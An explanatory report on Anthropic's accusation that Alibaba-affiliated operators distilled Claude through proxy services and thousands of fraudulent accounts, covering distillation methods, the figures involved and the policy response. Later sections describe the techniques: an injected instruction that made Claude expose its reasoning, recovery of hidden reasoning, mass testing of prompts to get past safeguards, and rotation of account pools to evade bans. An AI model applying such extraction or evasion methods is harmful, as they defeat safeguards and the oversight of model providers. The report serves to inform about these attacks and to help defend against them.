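# Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba's Qwen lab copied Claude through fake accounts

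## What is distillation, and who are Anthropic, Alibaba and Qwen?

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had run more than 28.8 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

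Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The technique is ordinary, and Alibaba openly uses it on its own models. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using it on Claude secretly and without permission.

### How distillation works

A developer begins by choosing prompts, or requests, to send to the teacher. This choice strongly affects what the student learns, since a student trained on programming problems improves mostly at programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the exchanges in Anthropic's letter targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. Writing prompts by hand is slow, so developers often use a model to help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Instruct,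 in which people write a small set of example instructions and a model then generates similar new tasks.

Next the developer sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the answer with it. An outside customer does this through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. In an agentic task, a model works through many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. To learn such a task, a student needs the tool calls and their results as well as the final answer. In an example from Van Duijn's textbook, a user asks about the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to take an umbrella. The model calls a forecasting tool, gets back rain for Saturday and clear skies for Sunday, and advises taking an umbrella on Saturday.

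Developers then filter the teacher's outputs, because a student model will also learn the teacher's mistakes. They remove near-duplicates and incoherent text, check the format, and often use another model to score what remains. Code and mathematics are easier to filter because a program can test whether an answer is right. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that filtering often matters as much as the volume of data. A raw count of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much useful training material a developer ended up with.

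The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example requests paired with the answers it should give. The student processes a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to make the token the teacher produced more likely. It does this for every token of every answer in the collection.

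### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it produces one. Someone with full access to the teacher can train the student on all of those probabilities, but anyone else has only the tokens the teacher produces.

Both approaches have a long history. According to *KDFP* (2026), Bucilua and colleagues introduced distillation in 2006 as a way to compress a large model into a small one, using data that the large model had generated. Hinton and colleagues recast it in 2015 as matching the teacher's probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

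$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token *v* at position *t*, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

With text alone, the teacher's probabilities drop out and the loss becomes the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answer:

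$$L_{\mathrm{NLL}} = -\sum_t \ln p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token the teacher actually produced. This is the loss in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Take a single position with three possible next words. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting was".

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the divergence | Text-only loss if the teacher produces this word |
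|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.392 | 0.92 |
| short | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.139 | 0.92 |
| cancelled | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 | 1.61 |

The contributions add up to a divergence of about 0.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With the full probabilities, training can correct all three words at once, raising "long" to 0.7 and halving the other two. If the student has only the text, and the teacher happened to produce "long", the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Training then raises the probability of "long", but that one example doesn't show that it should stop at 0.7.

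More examples supply the missing information. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the text-only loss in this case is 0.986, which is the divergence of 0.184 plus 0.802. The 0.802 reflects how unpredictable the teacher is, and training the student can't change it. So training on text pulls the student towards the same target as training on probabilities, but it is noisier and needs more data.

An outside API customer usually has no other option. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers of proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude cannot see the parameters, internal states or full probabilities, so they cannot use methods built on the Kullback-Leibler loss.

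Text-only training also has a weakness that more data does not fix. During training the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes, so errors build up over a long task. Chen and colleagues partly corrected this by collecting the student's own answers to the same prompts before training, then training it to prefer the teacher's answers. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and small Qwen and Llama models as students, this matched or beat a much more resource-intensive method in 15 of 16 comparisons, and it needed only text from the teacher.

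Another difficulty is that the teacher's text mixes its style with its decisions. For a model that operates a web browser, the decision is which button to click, and the phrasing around it is incidental. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a small student trained on a leading model's text has to learn both, and learning the style significantly hurts its performance.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

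Many current models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Suppose a shop has three boxes of twelve eggs and five eggs break. Asked how many unbroken eggs are left, a model might write the trace "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31" before answering "31".

Because the loss is computed over every token, a trace trains the student on each step, while a bare answer trains it only on a single number. The student can also write out steps when it solves problems later. Once it has written "36", for example, only a subtraction is left.

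Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, describe reasoning traces as a richer training signal than question-and-answer pairs. They had a language model rewrite a teacher's traces to make them worse training material while keeping the final answers correct. Training on the rewritten traces cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3%. Since the answers were still right, the damage must have come through the reasoning. The result supports their description indirectly, by suggesting that students learn a great deal from the steps, but the experiment did not measure how much good traces add over answers alone.

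Traces also help with reinforcement learning, which labs usually do after fine-tuning. In this stage, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. According to *NaturalThoughts* (2025), reinforcement learning alone does not widen a student's underlying range of reasoning, whereas a teacher's traces can add new patterns for it to build on. However, students can also inherit long and unnecessary reasoning, a problem that *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses. *NaturalThoughts* tackles this by mixing in some examples that contain only the final answer, depending on how hard the question is.

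All this makes a leading model's reasoning traces valuable to a competitor, and Anthropic tries to withhold them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes harvested transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic also alleges in the report that Alibaba's operators prompted Claude to write its reasoning into its visible answers so that they could turn it into fine-tuning data.

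### The two companies

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. It sells Claude as a chatbot and, through its API, to companies that build it into their own software. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) describes Anthropic as heavily backed by Amazon and as positioning itself around AI safety. Anthropic competes directly with Qwen and is the main source for the accusation, so it has a commercial stake in how people receive the claim.

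Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, built its business on online shopping and cloud computing. Qwen is the name of both its AI lab and the lab's models; Anthropic also calls the lab Tongyi Lab. Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. This is why academic researchers use them as students, including in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Other Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, are closed, and customers can use them only through Alibaba's own services.

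The distinction matters to Anthropic's argument because a lab that copies abilities into a closed model still controls who uses them, but it cannot take them back once it releases an open-weight model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a February post about three other Chinese labs, Anthropic warned that the risks multiply when developers release distilled models openly.

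The February post also calls distillation a legitimate method that leading labs routinely apply to their own models. They do this because a large model is slow and expensive to run, and a smaller one that has learned from it can handle many requests nearly as well for much less money.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen's engineers distilled large Qwen models into six smaller ones, with between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. They first trained each smaller model on text from the larger models. Then they had it write its own answers and adjusted its probabilities towards those of a larger Qwen model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They could match probabilities because Alibaba owned the larger model, whereas Claude would have given them only text. The report is good evidence that the lab knows distillation well, as every large AI lab does, but it doesn't indicate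 whether anyone at Alibaba distilled Claude.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorization. The training procedure is the same as in any other distillation. The definition is Anthropic's own, not a legal category. Anthropic's contractual rules are broader. They would also prohibit a small firm from openly training a rival chatbot on a few thousand of Claude's answers.

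Alibaba could not have become an ordinary Claude customer. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it tightened that restriction in September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Claude, wherever it operates, if firms headquartered in an unsupported region own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. A majority-owned Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore would therefore be barred too. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, listed Alibaba among the companies the change could affect.

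Anthropic's stated reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It added that such companies could use Claude to advance their own AI development, including through distillation. Anthropic said this seven months before it says the Alibaba campaign began.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, forbid all customers, Chinese or not, from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which expressly includes training competing AI models. Customers also may not resell access without Anthropic's approval, or help anyone else do any of these things. The resale ban is relevant because Anthropic says Chinese labs generally reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access and hide where requests come from. Anthropic's consumer terms, in effect since October 2025, contain a similar ban on training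 and resale. Most commercial providers forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, as van Duijn and colleagues note.

Anthropic's rules are harder to apply in less obvious cases. Its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits customers to train tools that do not compete with Anthropic's models, such as sentiment classifiers and summarisers, and prohibits training general-purpose chatbots. But the list of prohibited uses also includes "using Outputs as training targets for models", with no exception, and it is hard to see how anyone could train a summariser on Claude's summaries without doing that. The ambiguity does not help Alibaba much, because Qwen is a general-purpose model.

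The article gives a safety reason and a commercial reason for the policy. A model trained on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic cannot monitor what people do with it. Anthropic also does not want to provide the infrastructure for its competitors.

Anthropic does not claim to own Claude's answers. Its commercial terms give customers ownership of them, but Anthropic transfers whatever rights it has only "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms. A company that opened accounts under false names to train a rival model would not have complied. It is much less clear whether that company would also have broken any law.

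## What did Anthropic tell the senators?

Anthropic addressed its letter of 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat. The committee oversees US export controls as well as banking, and Anthropic wanted tighter controls on the advanced chips that China can obtain. Eastland reported in the Bloomberg story *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models* that the letter also went to other senators and to White House officials.

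The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, none from Anthropic, for a hearing on AI on 11 June, the morning after the date on the letter. One was from the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, and three were from research organisations, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now. According to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), Warren warned that advanced AI chips could end up in China. She and other members called for a markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) of bipartisan legislation to stop that, so at least one of Anthropic's requests concerned an issue the committee was already debating.

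The public learned of the letter two weeks later, on 24 June. Bloomberg reported it first, as Quartz (2026) noted, and Reuters, the Wall Street Journal, CNBC and the Financial Times ran their own stories. Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to discuss the specifics, so the public knows only what reporters quoted and paraphrased. Their paraphrases differ in a few places, including on some of what Anthropic alleged.

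### The allegations

Anthropic told the senators that the 28.8 million exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026. It called the accounts behind them fraudulent, a term that covers accounts opened with false identity or payment details and accounts that otherwise hide who is using them.

In the Reuters story that Euronext carried, Anthropic attributes the campaign to "operators affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen", which headlines shortened to Alibaba. "Affiliated" could cover employees, contractors or an outside firm working for the lab, and the term doesn't specify who at Alibaba, if anyone, approved the work. But Anthropic still held the company responsible. Bloomberg paraphrased it as warning that Alibaba and other Chinese labs were making systematic, unauthorised use of American models to build rival chatbots at a fraction of the cost.

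The operators targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they also targeted long-horizon task completion, which means finishing work that takes many steps. The three abilities overlap heavily. To fix a fault in a large program, for example, a model has to understand the code, decide which tools to use and keep going through dozens of steps without losing track.

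Anthropic also wrote that distillation helps China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, one of the company's most advanced models, sooner. As Reuters reported it, the claim is about how fast China is catching up, not about whether the fraudulent accounts had access to Mythos Preview or whether Qwen's models had come close to it. A lab could learn from a less capable Claude model and still reach Mythos-level abilities sooner, but the number of exchanges can't show how much sooner.

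Anthropic also argued that distillation turns billions of dollars of American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", and that models built this way often lack safety guardrails. It cited the Pentagon's decision on 8 June, two days before the date of the letter, to put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba denies any military affiliation and has sued to get off the list. The listing gave senators a reason to treat one company's complaint about a competitor as a matter of national security, though it has no bearing on who opened the Claude accounts.

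### What the numbers amount to

Counting both the first and the last day, 22 April to 5 June is 45 days. The reported totals then work out as follows:

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{45} = 640{,}000 \text{ exchanges a day}$$

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{25{,}000} \approx 1{,}150 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

$$\frac{1{,}150}{45} \approx 26 \text{ exchanges per account per day}$$

The daily total averages a little over seven exchanges per second. The true averages per account are slightly higher than these because Anthropic reported "more than" 28.8 million exchanges and "almost" 25,000 accounts.

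A person chatting with Claude could easily have twenty-six exchanges in an afternoon, and a programmer using it as a coding agent could have that many in a single task, because each step usually involves a new request. If every account had behaved like the average one, a daily limit low enough to catch them would also have blocked ordinary customers. Anthropic made a related point in its February post about three other Chinese labs, where it wrote that a single prompt may look harmless and that the giveaway is variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

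But the average probably describes few of the real accounts. It assumes that all 25,000 were active for all 45 days, whereas Anthropic said in February that when it banned an account in one of these networks, a new one took its place. The total would then include many accounts that lasted only a short time. The same 28.8 million exchanges fit very different patterns of use:

| If an account lasted on average | Accounts active on a typical day | Exchanges per active account per day |
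|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 25,000 | 26 |
| 9 days | 5,000 | 128 |
| 1 day | about 560 | about 1,150 |

The reported parts of the letter don't show which row is closest. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, so even the top row is possible.

Use may also have been very uneven. If 1,000 of the accounts had produced half of the traffic, each would have averaged 320 exchanges a day over the 45 days, and the other 24,000 would have averaged about 13 each. The overall average would still be 26.

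Anthropic's count of 28.8 million may also include requests that had nothing to do with Qwen, if the accounts in the Alibaba case worked like the proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts. That network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to spot. Bloomberg and Reuters did not report whether Anthropic excluded such requests.

Exchanges also vary in how much training material they contain, from a one-line answer to a long stretch of code. If the operators mostly ran agentic tasks, and a task took 30 exchanges on average (a figure chosen only for illustration), the 28.8 million exchanges in the headlines would come to 960,000 completed tasks, before anyone filtered out the bad ones. That would still be a very large collection.

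### How it compares with the February cases

Anthropic had made a similar accusation on 23 February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies much smaller than Alibaba, had run over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web noted that the June letter was the first time Anthropic had accused a major Chinese technology conglomerate.

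| Lab | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the operators sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites of sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, use and coordination of tools |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | over 28.8 million | software engineering, agentic reasoning, long tasks |

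The Alibaba figure is more than twice MiniMax's and about 1.7 times the other three combined, but the number of accounts hardly changed. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account, compared with 1,150 for the campaign in the letter, so nearly all of the growth came from heavier use of each account. The operators may have become better at keeping accounts active, or may have used each one more intensively. Anthropic gave no start or end dates for the February campaigns, so daily rates can't be compared.

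According to Quartz, Anthropic called the Alibaba campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". Some coverage suggested a broader claim. Eastland's Bloomberg story said Anthropic had described it as the biggest effort yet by a Chinese company to exploit leading American labs' work. Anthropic only sees traffic to its own models, so it can't rule out a larger campaign against OpenAI or Google, or one against Claude that it never noticed. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm that summarised the Financial Times story, kept closer to the quoted wording and wrote of the largest levels that Anthropic had measured. In September, Anthropic published a larger count of over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

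"Largest" also refers only to the number of exchanges. DeepSeek's campaign was tiny by that measure, but Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which could provide the reward signal for another model's reinforcement learning. Such exchanges may well be worth more to a developer than routine steps in a coding task. The ranking of the four campaigns by size is therefore little evidence of which lab gained the most.

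### Did the campaign begin after the White House warning?

Anthropic told the senators in its letter that the Alibaba campaign took place after, and in defiance of, a White House memo against the copying of American models by Chinese companies, Bloomberg and The Next Web reported. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued the memo on 23 April 2026. In it, he distinguished these efforts from legitimate research by their "industrial scale" and their use of thousands of proxy accounts, and promised that the government would help American labs counter them.

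Anthropic's own dates don't quite fit that, since the campaign began on 22 April, a day before the memo. Quartz's paraphrase, that Alibaba "pressed forward" after the White House had put foreign companies on notice, does fit the dates. Without the full wording of the letter, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic overstated the point or reporters compressed it.

The discrepancy is small for most purposes. Forty-three of the 45 days fall after 23 April, as do more than 27 million of the exchanges if traffic was steady, so Anthropic can fairly say that nearly all of the activity followed the warning. But the campaign began before the memo existed, so the operators can't have launched it in defiance of the memo, and whoever set up the first accounts must have done so even earlier. Whether the operators continued in defiance depends on whether they knew of the memo and thought it applied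 to them, which the dates alone don't show.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic expressed support for what the government was already doing, including the sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies, and then made three requests.

One of Anthropic's requests was for clearer antitrust guidance. American antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and companies that compare notes on customers, or agree on whom to turn away, risk an accusation of collusion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information about distillation attempts, according to Bloomberg, and Anthropic wants to know what else the law allows. There is a good practical case for cooperation, because an operator banned by one lab can move to another. Anthropic said in February that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. But a broad permission could also help the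 largest labs coordinate against customers and smaller rivals who have done nothing wrong. The size of that risk depends on what the labs may share, because technical signs of an attack are much less sensitive than customers' names.

Anthropic also asked Congress to use export controls to limit China's access to advanced American computing power. Bloomberg described this as a restatement of the company's long-standing support for such controls, although Quartz reported a call for stricter ones. Anthropic had explained in February how the controls relate to distillation. Operators don't need advanced chips of their own to collect Claude's answers, but a lab does need chips to train a model on them, so a shortage limits how much use it can make of the answers. Anthropic added that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that export controls have failed, when much of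 that progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

The first part of this argument is sound, but it covers only the training, not the copying. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model". Under current rules, then, a Chinese lab that sends Claude millions of questions has not received a controlled export. The second part depends on how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. If it contributed little, the progress is still evidence that the controls are weak.

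Finally, Anthropic asked for penalties on companies that distil American models without permission. Of its requests, this one most directly addresses the conduct in the letter, and two senators were already preparing a similar amendment when the story broke. To penalise a company, the government must be confident about who was behind the accounts, so a penalty against Alibaba would depend heavily on Anthropic's attribution of the campaign.

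On 12 June, two days after the date on the letter, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. In response, Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. When the letter became public, the company was asking the government for tougher export controls on chips while trying to get the controls on its own models lifted.

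### The market's reaction

Alibaba's American depositary receipts, which represent its shares in US trading, fell by more than 3% on the news on Wednesday 24 June and went below $100 that afternoon. The Hong Kong market had closed before US trading began, so the shares there fell on Thursday, by as much as 4.8%. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s AI Theft Accusations Rattle Alibaba, Shares Sink to 16-Month Low* put them at their lowest in 16 months.

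The 4.8% drop was the day's low, and the shares may have closed higher. Investors also had other reasons to worry about Alibaba that week, including its lawsuit against the Pentagon and a possible law that could bar companies accused of distillation from doing business with Americans. Even investors who thought Anthropic's evidence was weak could have sold because sanctions had become more likely.

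Anthropic also had investors to consider, having filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Jay Ritter, an expert on such listings, told Osmonbekov that the affair could help Anthropic by making it look like a strategic asset in the rivalry with China, or hurt it by suggesting that competitors can copy its product cheaply. He expected the harm to profits to outweigh the benefit. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, was less worried because he thought American businesses didn't yet trust the cheaper Chinese models enough to switch. If Ritter is right, Anthropic took some commercial risk by making the accusation, which is slight evidence that it wasn't only trying to impress investors.

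## How was the campaign run, according to Anthropic?

On 10 September 2026, eleven weeks after the letter became public, Anthropic published a much fuller account of its allegations against Alibaba. It appeared as one case in a long threat report that also covers hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic calls the case GTG-16005, short for "Generative Threat Group", its internal term for people it has seen abusing AI. The company now counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. It also said which Claude models the operators had used, what kind of output they wanted and which Qwen models had benefited. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

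Anthropic alleges that the operators reached Claude through proxy services, made it write out its reasoning, saved the results and converted them into data for supervised fine-tuning. It says this data helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Most of these details come from Anthropic alone.

### The market for access to Claude

Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so a Chinese lab that wants Claude generally uses a proxy service, also called a transfer station. Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), an independent account of this market, explains how one works. The customer's software sends its requests to the station's server instead of to Anthropic. The server forwards each request from an account that looks legitimate and returns Claude's reply. Because the server is outside China, customers don't need a VPN to disguise their location. They pay in yuan through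 WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a foreign bank card either.

A transfer station is the middle of a supply chain. Some people register or buy Claude accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers, payment cards or ways past identity checks. The station's operator spreads requests across the accounts and tries to retire each one before Anthropic flags it. Resellers buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Independent sellers run those shops, so the listings are not evidence against the Qwen lab. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. If Anthropic shuts out one operator, another can still use the same suppliers and sell to the same customers.

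In February, Anthropic called these networks "hydra clusters" and said they distributed traffic over third-party cloud platforms as well as its own API. Relay software is easy to get. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, congressional investigators looked at two public collections of it that people had copied and modified about 11,000 times. The House Select Committee on China reported the investigation in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026).

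The customers Qian lists are professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists and companies that route internal work through a station. On Taobao, the investigators found top listings for Claude with 50,000 transactions. They also named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University as customers of relay operators. The committee published this on 16 April, six days before the campaign described in Anthropic's letter began, so Alibaba's reported connection to the market was already public. But Alibaba employs many programmers, who could have wanted Claude simply as a coding assistant.

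Anthropic's September report describes other customers of resellers. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run a network of more than 20 dating apps, where Claude posed as invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Someone else used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

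Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House have misread this market by treating the proxies as something a few labs designed to extract American models. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, similarly argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) that the distillation campaigns are an offshoot of a grey market that all sorts of paying users finance. The criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, which wrote in February that the labs use commercial services and in September that many kinds of organisation share the same networks.

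If the operators bought access from an existing station of the kind Qian describes, its suppliers may have opened the fraudulent accounts, rather than anyone at Alibaba. Anthropic says that proxy services create such accounts, but it doesn't say who opened the ones in this case. A lab can also own the proxy. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set one up through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on it, but it makes no such claim about Alibaba.

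### Why some resellers keep the conversations

Transfer stations usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, roughly a seventh of the official price. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%.

Operators manage this partly by getting Claude for less than list price. They collect the free credit that Anthropic gives to new accounts, buy other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities. They also split a $200 subscription among several customers, since a flat-rate plan includes far more use than $200 would buy through the API. Accounts bought with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish what share of the market they make up.

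Some operators also cheat their customers by sending requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, whose work Qian cites, audited 17 proxies and found that this was widespread. On a medical benchmark, what was supposedly Gemini 2.5 scored 37% when accessed through proxies, while Google's official version scored almost 84%. A lab buying training data this way risks paying for a weaker model's answers. Anthropic's totals wouldn't include such requests, because they never reach Claude.

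The remaining source of income is the conversations. Every request and reply passes through the station's server, where the operator can save it. Records of coding agents are especially useful for training other models because they contain real engineering problems, long chains of steps and solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers say that cheap access attracts customers, while the real profit comes from the logs. If they are right, customers are paying to produce someone else's training data, often without knowing it.

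It is harder to establish how often operators sell these records. In May, Qian wrote that systematic harvesting and sale remained unverified, though collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear origin were circulating on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. But in September, Anthropic said that some proxy networks save exchanges to sell to labs, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had trained on conversations bought from data vendors.

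Anthropic says Alibaba's operators sent Claude their own requests. It does not accuse Alibaba of buying other users' old conversations. If Alibaba also bought such records from resellers, those exchanges would look to Anthropic like traffic from the original users, and the 151 million figure might well exclude them.

### Two pools of accounts

According to Anthropic, the operators reached Claude mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts. They relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards (card numbers that exist only online) and residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections. Together, these hid who opened each account, who paid for it and where its requests came from.

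Anthropic banned the first pool, and the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the ban or the size of the second pool. A quick move suggests that the second pool already existed, or that the operators could buy replacements at short notice. Either would fit the market Qian describes, where suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban.

Anthropic also found that some of the accounts were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, though it doesn't make clear whether these accounts were all in the second pool. Three competing Chinese companies appear to have been sharing infrastructure, which makes more sense if they were customers of the same proxy business than if Alibaba had built the network for itself. Anthropic therefore had to separate Alibaba's traffic from other customers' before counting it, and the accuracy of its total depends on that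 sorting.

On the busiest day, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{3{,}500} \approx 860 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

The true average is slightly lower, because the figures behind it were qualified with "nearly" and "more than". It works out at one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night, a pace that software can easily keep up but no person would. If an agentic task took 30 exchanges, as in the earlier illustration, each account would have completed about 29 tasks that day.

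The letter's figures average out to only 26 exchanges per account per day, assuming every account was active throughout. The higher peak-day average comes from a single, probably unusual day, so the two don't conflict. But it shows that the operators at least sometimes concentrated their traffic on a few thousand heavily used accounts, rather than spreading it so thinly that each account could pass for an ordinary customer.

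### Making Claude show its working

The operators used Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two successive versions of a large model that Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against two more capable models, Mythos Preview, which the June letter mentioned, and its successor, Mythos 5. Neither is generally available.

The operators most wanted the reasoning that Anthropic tries to withhold. Anthropic says the operators' system added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible text, marked off from the final answer.

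A fixed format is convenient at this scale because a program can separate the reasoning from the answer without anyone reading either. It also makes such a campaign harder to hide, because the same wording appears in millions of requests from supposedly unrelated customers.

Reasoning that a model writes out on request may differ from the private reasoning it would otherwise do. Anthropic calls both reasoning traces or chain-of-thought transcripts, and doesn't discuss how closely they matched in this case. The difference may not matter much for training a student model, because clear working that leads to a correct answer is useful even if it doesn't faithfully record how the teacher model got there.

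Anthropic says other labs used different methods. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from earlier conversations. One lab, which Anthropic does not name, first tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The method Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sounds rather simple by comparison, and the case stands out for its scale.

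The requests targeted the same abilities as in the letter, plus kernel development. In AI, a kernel is usually a small program that carries out a model's calculations efficiently on a particular chip. The word can also mean the core of an operating system, and Anthropic doesn't specify which it means, but the first seems more likely for an AI lab. Good kernels let a developer train and run models faster on the chips it already has, which would be valuable to a Chinese company with limited access to the best American chips.

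Anthropic does not explain where the operators got the requests they sent to Claude. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, but not Alibaba, of sending their own users' conversations to Claude, sometimes with names, email addresses and company secrets in them.

### From transcripts to Qwen

Anthropic says the operators saved the transcripts and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't mention any filtering by Alibaba, and it is unknown how many of the exchanges became usable examples.

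Anthropic says that the transcripts helped train Alibaba's models and that the operators distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This is a more serious claim than anything reporters quoted from the June letter, because it connects the fraudulent accounts to models that people use. But each version number can cover several models of different sizes, and Anthropic doesn't say which of them received the data, when, or how much of their training it made up. "Help train" could mean that the transcripts were the main part of the fine-tuning data or only a small addition to it.

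Anthropic could have observed the requests and replies, because they pass through its own systems. But storage, conversion and training would have taken place on someone else's computers, so for those steps it must be relying on other evidence or on inference.

### Claude as a research assistant

Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude for engineering work. It says Claude helped develop Alibaba's internal infrastructure for building models, its reinforcement learning environments and its research on model architecture, or how a model's components fit together.

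A reinforcement learning environment is a task for a model to practise on, together with a way of scoring the result. For example, it might contain a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass once the model fixes it. Labs need many of these environments, and building them takes a lot of skilled work. If Claude helped build one, Qwen could improve by practising in it without seeing anything Claude had written about the task itself.

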